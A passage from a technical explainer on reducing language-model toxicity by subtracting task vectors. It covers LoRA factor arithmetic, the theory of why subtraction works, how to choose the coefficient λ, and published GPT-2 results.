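The gap between the first two rows is λ(1 + λ)(B₂ − B₁)(A₂ − A₁), which is 0.015 here. It stays small as long as toxic training moves both factors only slightly from a common starting point, as in the Alpaca-LoRA experiment.

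Separately trained adapters have no such closeness. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs can learn similar changes but store them in unrelated factors. Combining the factors then introduces the same mixed terms as averaging them, which *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) calls products of misaligned factorizations. It also gives the intended terms the wrong weights. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that blending two adapters this way with weights λ and 1 − λ gives their own products the weights λ² and (1 − λ)². In the experiments of *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately typically lowered average performance by over 10% compared with merging the products. Those experiments added adapters, but the same unwanted terms appear in subtraction.

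Zhang and colleagues define the sum of two adapters as adding A to A and B to B. Their edit of Alpaca-LoRA is therefore arithmetic on the factors, and the natural reading gives 0.855. However, their definition of negation reverses only B. Taken literally, the two definitions together subtract the Bs and add the As, which gives 1.845 and moves the number in the wrong direction, past the toxic value. The equations alone don't settle which rule they used. But at their λ of 0.4, the literal rule would multiply the instruction adapter by roughly 1.8, which is hard to reconcile with the small loss of helpfulness they measured on ordinary requests, so they probably subtracted each factor.

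The literal rule is nonetheless an option in the AdapterHub adapter library, whose documentation, *Merging Adapters*, credits it to Zhang and colleagues. By default, the library normalises the weights given to the adapters. If it does so by dividing them by their sum, a single toxic adapter with weight −1 ends up with weight +1, so the library adds the adapter instead of subtracting it and produces the toxic model. Users can switch normalisation off.

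PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, offers both kinds of arithmetic. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the "linear" option combines the adapters' factors, the "svd" option combines their products, and the "cat" option behaves as if both adapters were active at their chosen weights. PEFT's function for combining adapters accepted only positive weights until version 0.18.0, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2025), so older versions can't do the subtraction directly.

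Concatenation, the idea behind "cat", is exact and easy to do by hand. It places (1 + λ)B₁ and −λB₂ side by side in one wide matrix and stacks A₁ on top of A₂ in one tall matrix. The product of these two matrices is (1 + λ)B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂, with no unwanted terms. With the single numbers, it is 1.5 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.84.

The combined adapter has twice the rank, so two rank-16 adapters make one of rank 32. Software that divides α by the rank will then scale the combined adapter by half as much unless the developer doubles α. To return to the original rank, a developer can use singular value decomposition to find the closest rank-16 approximation, as *Latent Merger* (2026) does when averaging adapters. This loses some of the change, which merging the full product into the weights avoids.

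### Checking the edit

Two tests catch most of these mistakes before anyone samples text. At λ = 0, the edited model must match the original. Adding the toxic vector at λ = 1, instead of subtracting it, must reproduce the toxic model.

The best way to compare the models is by their next-token scores on a few fixed prompts, allowing for small rounding differences. Toxicity rates vary too much from one sample to the next. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of an adapter during training, has to be off, or even identical models will give different scores.

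The test at λ = 0 catches trained biases left in the model and frozen weights changed by an initialization scheme. It also catches simple sign reversal in (IA)³, which sets every multiplier to 0 instead of 1. The addition test catches a missing α/r, a skipped layer or a tensor edited twice. It also catches transposed matrices, a particular risk with GPT-2, which stores its weight matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to most models. In GPT-2 Large the query and value parts are each 1,280 by 1,280, so adding BA in the wrong orientation raises no error.

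A program can pass both tests and still subtract incorrectly. If it reverses the signs of both B and A, it handles λ = 0 and addition correctly but produces the toxic model when it should subtract. Averaging the weights of the toxic model and the edited model at λ = 1 catches this error, because the result should be the original weights. A program that applies λ to both factors passes this test too, because λ² equals λ at 0 and 1. Its error shows up at λ = 0.5, where the weight change should be half as large as at λ = 1 but is only a quarter as large.

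With full weights, none of these tests detects a wrong starting checkpoint θ′, because adding θ_toxic − θ′ to θ′ gives θ_toxic whatever θ′ is. The developer therefore has to record which file the toxic training started from, for instance by saving its checksum, and confirm that the subtraction uses the same file.

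## Why the subtraction lowers toxicity

Training on toxic text makes such text more probable, but subtracting the resulting weight change does not necessarily make it less probable. At some points in weight space, adding and subtracting the same change would both make toxic text more probable. The usual argument for the method is that a language model's weights are not at such a point.

### Slope and curvature

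Let L(θ) be the model's loss on toxic text, and let g be its gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the loss changes with each weight. For a small λ,

L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ g·τ

where g·τ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Toxic training moves the weights downhill, so g·τ is negative and the subtraction raises the loss. A higher loss means that the model gives toxic text a lower probability.

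This requires the loss to start falling as soon as the weights move in the direction of τ, not just to be lower at the end. Ilharco and colleagues support this assumption by citing earlier findings that performance improves steadily along the straight line from a model's original weights to its fine-tuned ones. If the loss also curves upward along that line, the subtraction raises it by at least λ times the amount that toxic training lowered it.

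The same formula applies to a control task with loss L_c and gradient g_c. To first order, the edit barely changes L_c if g_c·τ is close to zero. This can happen if the toxic vector τ is nearly orthogonal to g_c, so that it points in a direction unrelated to the control task. Or g_c itself may be tiny, because the original training has already brought the loss on ordinary text close to a minimum.

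The flatness doesn't last. Adding the second-order term gives

L_c(θ − λτ) ≈ L_c(θ) − λ g_c·τ + ½λ² τᵀH_cτ

where the matrix H_c holds the curvature of the loss. Doubling λ doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term. At small λ, toxicity therefore falls roughly in proportion to λ while the damage to ordinary text is still slight, and at larger λ the damage catches up.

Zhang and colleagues' (IA)³ adapter for GPT-2 Large allows a rough estimate of both terms. Perplexity rose from 16.44 to 17.33 with the toxic change added, and to 16.92 with 0.6 of it subtracted. If the slope term dominated, one of these two moves would have lowered perplexity. Fitting the formula to the logarithms of these figures gives a rise in loss of about

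0.010λ + 0.063λ²

so the curvature term is the larger one once λ passes about 0.16. Two measurements always fit two unknowns exactly, so this can't confirm that the quadratic form is right.

As expected, Ilharco and colleagues found that in image models, raising λ at first lowered accuracy on the task to be forgotten faster than accuracy on the control task. A random vector of the same length did not produce this difference.

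### What happens to the next word

For each possible next word, a language model computes a score called a logit, z. The word's probability p is proportional to exp(z). (This treats each word as one token.) Suppose that moving the weights along τ changes every logit in a straight line. Subtracting λτ then gives

z_edit = z − λ(z_toxic − z) = (1 + λ)z − λz_toxic

and taking exponentials gives

p_edit ∝ p · (p / p_toxic)^λ

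The edit multiplies each word's probability by a power of the ratio between its original and toxic probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example the model chooses among three words, the first of which is an insult:

| | Insult | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Toxic model | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Edited, λ = 0.5 | 1.5% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
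| Edited, λ = 1 | 0.4% | 67.5% | 32.1% |
| Edited, λ = 2 | 0.03% | 72.0% | 28.0% |

At λ = 1 the insult's share before rescaling is 0.05 × (0.05/0.40) = 0.00625. The other two words have shares of 1.029 and 0.490, so after rescaling the insult's share is 0.00625/1.525, or about 0.4%.

The third word is harmless, yet both toxic training and the edit make it less likely. Toxic training cut the second word's probability by a larger factor, so the second word gains more when the edit reverses that training. An ideal toxic vector would scale the probabilities of all harmless words by the same factor, but a real one also carries the style and subjects of its training comments, so it changes the harmless words' relative probabilities.

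The formula also suggests why a large λ produces nonsense. If a word has an original probability of 1 in 10,000 and toxic training makes it a hundred times rarer, the edit at λ = 1 multiplies its probability by 100, to about 1%. At λ = 2 the edit multiplies it by 10,000, and the word becomes one of the most likely choices, whether or not it makes sense in the sentence.

A developer can also apply this formula directly by running the original and toxic models side by side and combining their logits at every word. DExperts, a 2021 method that Ilharco and colleagues cite, takes a similar approach, using "expert" and "anti-expert" models to steer text during generation. Combining logits works even if they don't change linearly with the weights, but the developer has to keep the toxic model and run it for every word. Subtracting weights approximates the same result in a single model.

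### How straight the line is

Ilharco and colleagues tested a related approximation by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned image models and comparing the result with averaging the two models' outputs. The accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99, and averaging outputs was slightly more accurate. The approximation has less support for subtraction, which extrapolates beyond the trained models instead of staying between them.

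A more direct test comes from Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They replaced CLIP with its linearised version, in which outputs change in an exact straight line as the weights move:

f_lin(x; θ + τ) = f(x; θ) + τ·∇f(x; θ)

With the same task vector, the linearised model was clearly less accurate than the real one on the individual tasks. The two would have performed equally well if fine-tuning used only the linear part of the model's behaviour, so it must also use the nonlinear part.

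For subtraction, though, the linearised models did better. The team subtracted each of eight task vectors in turn, with the same 95% floor on general accuracy as in the NegMerge tests:

| Average accuracy on the task to be forgotten | Smallest CLIP model | Largest CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary subtraction | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Same vectors, linearised model | 14.8% | 12.1% |
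| Vectors trained in the linearised model | 10.9% | 7.9% |

The straight-line part of the vector's effect seems to cause the forgetting, while the curved part seems to interfere with it. This is encouraging for the probability formula, which describes only the straight-line part. Linearisation is still not an easy way to improve detoxification, because the developer would have to deploy the linearised model itself, which takes two to three times as long to run. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not test linearisation on toxic text.

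### Why the edit spares other tasks

Ilharco and colleagues compared CLIP task vectors for different image tasks and found them close to orthogonal, except for pairs of similar tasks, such as two kinds of satellite photograph, or handwritten digits and house numbers. They speculate that orthogonality lets a developer combine vectors with little interference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because unrelated vectors of this size would also be nearly orthogonal. Two random lists of 774 million numbers, the size of GPT-2 Large, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00004. The exceptions are more informative, since they suggest that vectors overlap more when their tasks do. The first-order argument also depends on τ being orthogonal to the control task's gradient, rather than to its vector. The vector lies exactly along that gradient only after a single step of plain gradient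 descent, and may drift away from it over thousands of steps.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues look at the model's outputs instead of comparing vectors. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its outputs only on that task's own inputs. For a single toxic vector the condition is

f(x; θ − λτ) = f(x; θ) for every input x outside the toxic task

They argue that this is the only condition task arithmetic needs. To measure departures from it, they added two task vectors to CLIP and counted how often the second vector changed a prediction on the first task's images. Such changes were rare near the original weights and became common once both vectors had coefficients above 1. In larger models, the changes stayed rare over a wider range of coefficients.

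The property comes from pre-training. When the team fine-tuned copies of the smallest model from random weights, the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their vectors together produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as an untrained one. For language, the team tested T5-Base, a text-to-text model, on one pair of tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions. They also found a region of low interference around its original weights.

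The definition fits toxicity poorly because it assumes that different tasks have different inputs. Photographs of cars are easy to distinguish from photographs of digits, but toxic and harmless sentences often begin with the same words, and GPT-2 sometimes continues harmless prompts with abuse. An edit that left the model's behaviour on those prompts unchanged would not prevent the abuse. Detoxification requires separating possible continuations of the same prompt, which the experiments on CLIP and T5 did not measure.

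Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, ask what could cause disentanglement. In a linearised model, they show, a toxic vector leaves another task alone exactly when

τ·J(x) = 0 for every input x of that task

where J(x) is the gradient of the model's output on x. This is stricter than the condition on g_c, which averages over all the control texts. An edit could make half of them harder to predict and the other half easier and still leave the average loss unchanged.

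The paper's explanation is that a model may use separate internal features for separate tasks. Each column of a weight matrix computes one feature, and the proof in the supplementary material considers each column separately. If the model doesn't use a column for toxic text, training on toxic text barely changes it. If the model does use it for toxic text, then by assumption it doesn't use it for the other task, so changing the column doesn't affect that task's output. In both cases, the column contributes little or nothing to τ·J(x).

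Liu and colleagues say that this separation rarely holds in practice. It is especially unlikely for toxic text, because an insult needs the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary as any other sentence. They cite the nearly 90-degree angles between most columns of CLIP's weight matrices as a measurable sign of separate features. But random columns of that length also meet at nearly 90 degrees, so the angles are little evidence of whether the features are separate. They also propose a fine-tuning penalty that keeps the columns of the weight change orthogonal to one another, and report that it improves several task-arithmetic methods. A developer could add this penalty when training a toxic model, though the published tests used image tasks.

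### When the model already shows the behaviour strongly

Ilharco and colleagues found that, on their image tasks, larger gains from fine-tuning went with larger losses after subtraction. They suggest that a small gain gives a less clear direction for improving the model, and so a less clear direction for making it worse.

The accuracy a model gains from fine-tuning on a task is only loosely related to the accuracy it loses when the weight change is subtracted. Calculated from the per-task results, the correlation is about 0.5 for the smallest CLIP model and 0.25 for the largest. In the largest, fine-tuning on handwritten digits raised accuracy by 23 points and subtraction lowered it by 74, while for traffic signs the gain was 49 points and the loss was 44. This is partly because a model can't lose more accuracy than it started with, and the original model recognised only about half the traffic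 signs.

Both earlier arguments imply that subtraction has less effect when toxic training has changed the model less. If toxic training lowers the loss only slightly, the guaranteed rise from subtraction is also slight. In the probability formula, a word that toxic training barely affects has a ratio close to 1, so subtraction barely affects it either. Suppose a model already gives an insult a probability of 38%, and toxic training raises it to 40%. Subtracting at λ = 1 lowers it only to about 36%, even though the edit is needed far more here than in the model that started at 5%.

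Ilharco and colleagues warn that negation works less well on behaviour that a model already shows strongly. It suits GPT-2 Large, which rarely wrote toxic text before toxic training and often did afterwards, but would be poorly suited to a model trained largely on abusive forums. For such cases they suggest gradient ascent, which trains a copy of the model to predict the unwanted text worse. Full gradient ascent severely damages the model, but on image tasks, moving the original weights only part of the way toward the copy gave a better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy on control tasks than subtraction did.

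### What the proofs cover

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, present a corollary about negation but define the negated weights incorrectly. They subtract the task vector τ from the fine-tuned model, which only restores the original model. As stated, the corollary therefore shows only that the fine-tuned model has lower error than the original. The proof in their appendix correctly subtracts τ from the original weights, but it still compares the result with the fine-tuned model, whereas showing that an edit removes something requires a comparison with the original.

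Their algebra is easy to extend. Let d be the amount by which fine-tuning changes the output on some input, and assume, as they do, that fine-tuning learns the right answer apart from noise. The original model then misses by d and the edited model by (1 + λ)d. With squared error, the edited model is worse than the original by

(1 + λ)²d² − d² = (2λ + λ²)d²

which is 3d² at λ = 1. Negation therefore does make the model worse at the task in this setting, and by more when fine-tuning taught it more. But the setting is a very wide network predicting a single number, and the corollary does not address harm to other tasks. The experiments on GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, added task vectors and did not subtract any.

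Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, do cover harm to other tasks, and their proof does not rely on linearisation. They study a transformer with one layer and one attention head that sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a pattern, and the label depends on whether the pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The number α, between −1 and 1, measures how similar two tasks' patterns are. The edited model adds the vector of the task to keep and subtracts λ times the vector of the task to forget. With enough training on each task, the theorem guarantees a low error on the first and a high error on the second under these conditions:

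| Relation between the tasks | Values of λ covered |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (α = 0) | Zero or more |
| Contradictory (α below 0) | From a small positive value up to a limit of order 1/α² |
| Aligned (α above 0, but not close to 1) | Zero, or slightly negative, which adds the vector |

The bound on the kept task's error also grows in proportion to λ, so the guarantee weakens as the developer subtracts more.

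Ordinary and toxic writing have a great deal in common, so they are closest to the aligned case, where the theorem covers no subtraction at all. Even in the favourable cases, the guarantee is weaker than it seems. For unrelated tasks, the theorem's model meets the condition at λ = 0, with nothing subtracted, because it starts from random weights and has never learned the task it is supposed to forget, whereas GPT-2 has already learned to write toxic text before the edit.

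The experiments by Li and colleagues are closer to practice. They trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, and coloured the digits so that two versions of the task were unrelated, contradictory or aligned. With unrelated tasks, subtracting 0.6 times one task's vector cut accuracy on that task to 50%, no better than guessing, and left accuracy on the other at 95%. With contradictory tasks, subtracting one task's whole vector cut accuracy on that task to 5% and left the other at 94%. With aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing.

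They also tested Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They first trained it on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector learned from the first Harry Potter book alone. The score below measures how closely the model's text matches the original book:

| Book | Fall in score, full fine-tuning | Fall in score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book (target) | 37% | 36% |
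| Second Harry Potter book | 35% | 24% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 15% | 14% |

With full fine-tuning, the subtraction removed the second Harry Potter book from the model almost as thoroughly as the first. Subtracting the LoRA vector removed nearly as much of the first book, which was the target, but left more of the second.

The non-toxic text most similar to a toxic vector's training data is probably heated but legitimate arguments, quotations of abuse in news reports, and discussions of the groups that abusive comments name most often. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would mostly miss damage to the model's performance on such text, as would the general control tasks on which LLaMA-2-7B lost accuracy as λ increased. A developer could check for this damage by measuring perplexity on Civil Comments that raters marked as non-toxic, including those that mention the same groups as the toxic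 training text.

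## Choosing how much to subtract

Subtracting too little leaves the model toxic, while too much damages its writing and other abilities. Nobody can yet calculate the right λ from the vector alone, so developers try several values and measure the results. Zhang and colleagues list the need for this tuning as a limitation of their method.

### The perplexity rule

Ilharco and colleagues made an edited GPT-2 for every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured each model's perplexity on WikiText-103 and reported results for the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's. Zhang and colleagues used the same rule and step size.

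This sweep uses made-up numbers, for a model whose original perplexity is 16.40:

| λ | Perplexity (illustrative) | Toxic generation rate (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.40 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 16.48 | 3.5% |
| 0.4 | 16.72 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.88 | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 17.08 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.60 | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 18.28 | 0.8% |

The perplexity limit is 16.90, so the rule gives λ = 0.5. The rule doesn't use the toxicity column. It subtracts as much as the perplexity limit allows, on the assumption that more subtraction always means less toxicity.

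Ignoring toxicity does make the choice stable, because perplexity on a fixed text is the same every time, apart from rounding. A toxic generation rate of 2% measured on 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference between 2.0% and 1.6% in the table could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues report these choices for GPT-2 Large, whose original perplexity in their tests was 16.44:

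| Toxic vector from | Chosen λ | Perplexity after the edit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 16.94 | 0.50 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 16.67 | 0.23 |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 | 16.92 | 0.48 |

### Comparing λ between vectors

The table doesn't show that the LoRA edit was twice as strong as the edit from full fine-tuning. An edit moves the weights by a distance of λ‖τ‖, where ‖τ‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A longer vector therefore needs a smaller λ for the same edit. A more useful figure is the size of the edit relative to the size of the model:

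relative edit size = λ‖τ‖ / ‖θ‖

In the two-weight example from the start, θ was (0.50, −0.20) and τ was (0.08, −0.06). Their lengths are 0.54 and 0.10, so λ = 0.5 gives a relative edit size of about 9%. If training had moved the weights twice as far in the same direction, λ = 0.25 would give the same edited model.

Published values of λ are hard to compare unless the papers also report the lengths of the toxic vectors. Zhang and colleagues used 0.4 for Alpaca-LoRA. Damirchi and colleagues discuss results on LLaMA-2-7B at values between 4.5 and 5, far above those usually tried, but they had first removed the part of the toxic vector that it shared with other training, which shortens it. Vector lengths can also differ between model families, so a λ that worked in one is only a first guess for another.

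Some comparisons don't tune λ. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a task-vector baseline that trains a model until it overfits the text to be forgotten, then subtracts the entire weight change (λ = 1). Overfitting tends to make this change larger. If such a baseline does badly, the cause may be the amount subtracted rather than the method.

There is also a theoretical reason to report the size of the edit. A theorem in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) limits how much negation can raise the loss on another task to

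L · C · (3/2 + ε)

Here L is a constant for the other task, C is small when fine-tuning changed the weights little, and ε limits the cosine similarity between the tasks' vectors. Since ε is between 0 and 1, the last factor stays between 1.5 and 2.5. The guarantee therefore depends much more on the size of the weight change than on whether the tasks' vectors overlap.

With LoRA, the relevant length is that of the product BA, including its scaling constant. The lengths of the separate factors won't do, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes them without changing the edit. The identity

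‖BA‖² = trace( (BᵀB)(AAᵀ) )

gives the right length using only small r-by-r matrices. The difference can be large. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, a study of robot-control models, give the length of one task vector as about 83 when measured on the full weight change and 35.4 when measured on its LoRA factors.

An edit's length still isn't enough to predict its effect. In the same study, subtracting the vector for a robot skill stopped the robot from performing that skill, while a random change of equal length cut the robot's success by only about a quarter.

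### Testing the perplexity rule

In the LoRA experiment, the grid stopped at λ = 1, where perplexity had risen by only 0.23, less than half of the 0.5 the rule allows. A quadratic fit to the LoRA perplexities, like the one above for (IA)³, reaches that limit at roughly λ = 1.35. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a longer grid would have given a λ of about 1.3.

At λ = 1, only one text in 1,000 was toxic, so subtracting more would have reduced fluency without measurably reducing toxicity. Always choosing the largest permitted λ will have this result whenever a vector works well.

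Ilharco and colleagues' edit of GPT-2 Small also left most of the allowed increase in perplexity unused, raising it only from 25.2 to 25.3. Either the grid again ended at λ = 1, or the next step of 0.1 pushed perplexity over the limit. Extending the grid to larger values of λ would solve the first problem, and using smaller steps would solve the second.

The fixed limit of 0.5 points is also loosest for the strongest models, which have the most ability to lose. It is 2% of GPT-2 Small's perplexity and 3% of GPT-2 Large's, which is 16.4. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 6.10 for LLaMA-2-7B, so the limit there is 8%. For LLaMA-2-70B, at 3.68, it is almost 14%. A percentage limit would be fairer, because a given percentage rise in perplexity is always the same rise in loss per token. The 3% allowed for GPT-2 Large would be 0.18 points for LLaMA-2-7B.

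A more basic problem is that perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to reasoning and knowledge. Wang, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity and ability for several edits of LLaMA-2-7B. Their ability score averages four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (hard reasoning problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TydiQA (reading questions in several languages). Their method trains a linear classifier (a probe) to recognise toxic text from one layer's activations, then adds the probe's direction to selected rows of the weights.

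| Edit | Perplexity | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | 35.9 |
| Task vector | 7.69 | 31.5 |
| Toxic direction subtracted from the last layer's activations | 7.76 | 21.6 |
| Probe method, probe from layer 1 | 6.85 | 28.8 |
| Probe method, probe from layer 31 | 7.26 | 34.4 |

The second and third rows have almost the same perplexity, but their ability scores are ten points apart. In the last two rows, the edit with the lower perplexity damaged ability more. These are different kinds of edit, so perplexity and ability might be more closely related when λ increases along a single vector. But the table doesn't justify treating a perplexity rise of 0.5 as harmless or a larger one as ruinous.

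Perplexity is also measured on text written by people, so it can miss errors that build up when the model continues from its own output. A slightly odd word becomes part of the input for the next one, which can make further errors more likely. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw something similar in robots. Adding two skill vectors raised the loss on recorded data by less than subtracting one vector did, but the addition ruined a robot's behaviour, while the subtraction left another skill working.

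### Limits on control tasks

The obvious fix is to limit the damage on control tasks directly, as the 95% floor in the image experiments above does. Ilharco and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and took the largest value that met the floor on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test. The floor is a percentage, so it scales with each model's starting score.

A 95% rule for average ability would set the minimum score for LLaMA-2-7B at 34.1. The layer-31 probe edit would pass, although its perplexity rose by more than twice the increase allowed by the perplexity rule. The task vector would fail both tests.

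An average can hide a serious loss, so each task needs its own floor. Subtracting the toxic direction from activations raised the GSM8K score from 14.6 to 15.5 while cutting BBH from 39.0 to 15.7. Two details matter when setting the floors:

- On a multiple-choice test, guessing earns points. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Falling from 41.7 to 39.6 keeps 95% of the score but loses an eighth of the part above guessing. It is better to apply the percentage to that part.
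- On a test where the model scores 14.6%, a 5% loss is only 0.7 points. That is within chance variation for a test of a thousand questions, so a floor this tight needs a bigger test.

As expected from the slope-and-curvature argument, damage to control tasks tends to appear only at larger values of λ. Damirchi and colleagues saw accuracy drop only once λ passed a certain point. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans vectors used to make language models forget chosen material, reports a similar pattern. Raising the coefficient often improved both forgetting and general usefulness at first, but raising it too far reduced performance on what the model was meant to keep.

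Like the perplexity rule, though, the 95% rule selects the largest λ it allows. It limits the damage but doesn't test whether the last part of the subtraction reduced toxicity.

### The smallest λ that reaches a target

The alternative is to decide how much toxicity is acceptable and stop subtracting once the model reaches that level. Wang, Guo and colleagues used this kind of rule with models that control a simulated robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They trained a separate copy on each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted each skill's vector from a model that could perform all ten. They looked for the smallest λ at which the robot never succeeded at the unwanted skill.

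The drawer skill shows why stopping early helps. At λ = 0.5 the robot still opened the middle drawer in 60% of attempts, and at λ = 0.7 it never did. Subtracting more only reduced success on three other skills, which averaged 75% at λ = 0.7, 38% at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 1.5.

For five of the ten skills, subtracting at λ = 1 mostly removed the target skill and left a good part of the others intact. Three more skills disappeared only at λ = 1.25 or 1.5. By 1.5, the robot failed at everything. For the last two skills, subtracting at λ = 1 removed the target and all nine others.

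For the five favourable skills, the team then tested the chosen λ from 20 starting positions that had played no part in the choice. The robot failed at the target skill every time. The third column gives the average share of their original success that the nine other skills kept:

| Skill removed | Chosen λ | Other skills kept | Success on the worst-hit other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 78% | 35% |
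| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 4% | 0% |

All five edits looked perfect when judged only by the target, but the other skills kept just 52% of their success on average, and every edit badly damaged at least one of them.

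The cream cheese result came from requiring zero successes on the target skill. At λ = 1, the robot still succeeded at that skill in 15% of attempts, and the other skills kept 64% of their success. Raising λ to 1.25 eliminated the remaining successes but destroyed nearly everything else, though the two results come from different starting positions. The team had chosen this λ by testing only the target skill, so the damage appeared only in the later test. A rule that picks the smallest λ meeting a target also needs limits on the damage to control tasks, and the target needs to allow some successes. Zero successes in 20 attempts is weak evidence that the skill is gone, since the true success rate could be as high as 16%.

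The right λ also varied between training runs. When the team trained the middle-drawer vector three times with the same settings, subtracting each result at λ = 1 left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5%. A developer who retrains a toxic vector should therefore choose λ again.

The effect of a small error in λ varies. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which subtracts vectors to remove hidden triggers from image models, found that moving λ by up to 10% from its best value changed very little. Removing the top-drawer robot skill was much more sensitive to λ. Lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.9 brought the unwanted skill back in 25% of attempts, while raising it to 1.1 cut average success on three other skills from 53% to 30%.

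The robot experiments are useful mainly as a warning about method, because they tested every other skill separately and the GPT-2 experiments did not. Their figures can't be used to predict what will happen with toxic text, because a robot skill succeeds or fails while toxicity is a matter of degree, and because all the robot tests took place in simulation.

### A procedure for choosing λ

The following procedure searches for the smallest λ that reduces toxicity enough, and limits how much the subtraction may damage the model. The percentages are reasonable starting points, but no published experiment has established them for toxic text.

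1. Divide the prompts into a validation set, for choosing λ, and a test set, for measuring the final model. Keep prompts from the same source document together. Divide the control questions in the same way.
2. Before running anything, write down the toxicity target and the limits on damage. For example, aim for a toxic generation rate below 1%, a rise in perplexity of at most 3%, and at least 95% of the original above-guessing score on every control task.
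3. Try widely spaced values first, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Continue past 1 if the model has neither reached the target nor broken a limit.
4. Try finer steps around the smallest value that reaches the target. Use several thousand samples per model, because 1,000 can't reliably separate a rate of 1% from one of 2%.
5. Take the smallest λ that reaches the target within all the limits. If there is none, train a better vector or use another method.
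6. Read a few dozen outputs from the chosen model and from the models one step on either side.
7. Run the chosen model on the test set once, and report that result.

The separate test set matters because choosing among many models favours those that scored well by chance. If several values of λ have true toxicity rates near 1%, the smallest one that passes may have done so by chance, and its validation score will make the model look less toxic than it is. Trying another λ after seeing the test results causes the same problem with the test score.

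Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the counts behind every rate, the result on each control task, the average and the worst case, and which data were used for selection and which for testing. For a toxic vector, the report should also give λ, the relative edit size and the training length, because training length, like λ, controls the strength of the edit. When Wang, Yue and colleagues trained their task-vector baseline for longer, it generally got better at the intended change, but its general ability fell sharply as it approached the results of their own method.

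### Signs of subtracting too much

Some of the warning signs appear only in the text itself.

Repetition is the easiest to spot. In one example from Wang, Yue and colleagues, whose method is a different kind of edit, the edited model replaces an insult about a minority group with the harmless but meaningless claim that its members are "a part of the very thing they are a part of". Automatically counting repeated phrases, very short outputs and empty ones will catch many such cases.

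Evasive text is harder to detect because it can be fluent. Zhang and colleagues print two continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial" from GPT-2 Large after the LoRA subtraction. One becomes a description of an art festival for children, with works about resilience, equality, family and unity. One sample can't establish a pattern, but if most replies to heated prompts drift toward wholesome subjects, the edit has probably removed the model's ability to discuss a disagreement as well as its abusive language. Prompts that call for a frank but civil argument would test this.

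If the toxic generation rate has stopped falling while perplexity keeps rising or control scores keep dropping, further subtraction only does harm. A gap between the toxic generation rate and the average toxicity score is another bad sign. When Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 Large, the model produced gibberish that the classifier could not clearly label as toxic or nontoxic. Its toxic generation rate fell to 0%, but its average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

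## Toxicity and fluency after subtraction in three sizes of GPT-2

The best-known results for this method come from Ilharco and colleagues, who edited GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), Medium (355 million) and Large (774 million) in 2022. They sampled 1,000 continuations of the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" from each model and scored them with Detoxify. They chose this prompt because it makes toxic continuations more likely. Other prompts gave similar results in their early trials.

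| Model | Toxic generation rate, original | Toxic generation rate, edited | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.7% | 2.5% | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Medium | 4.3% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| Large | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 |

The rises in perplexity are small because the team picked λ to keep them within 0.5. The main finding is that, within that limit, subtraction removed five-sixths of the toxicity in GPT-2 Large but only a third in GPT-2 Small.

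### What the controls rule out

Many changes to a model could lower its toxicity score, so the team compared the edit of GPT-2 Large with three alternatives:

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic generation rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
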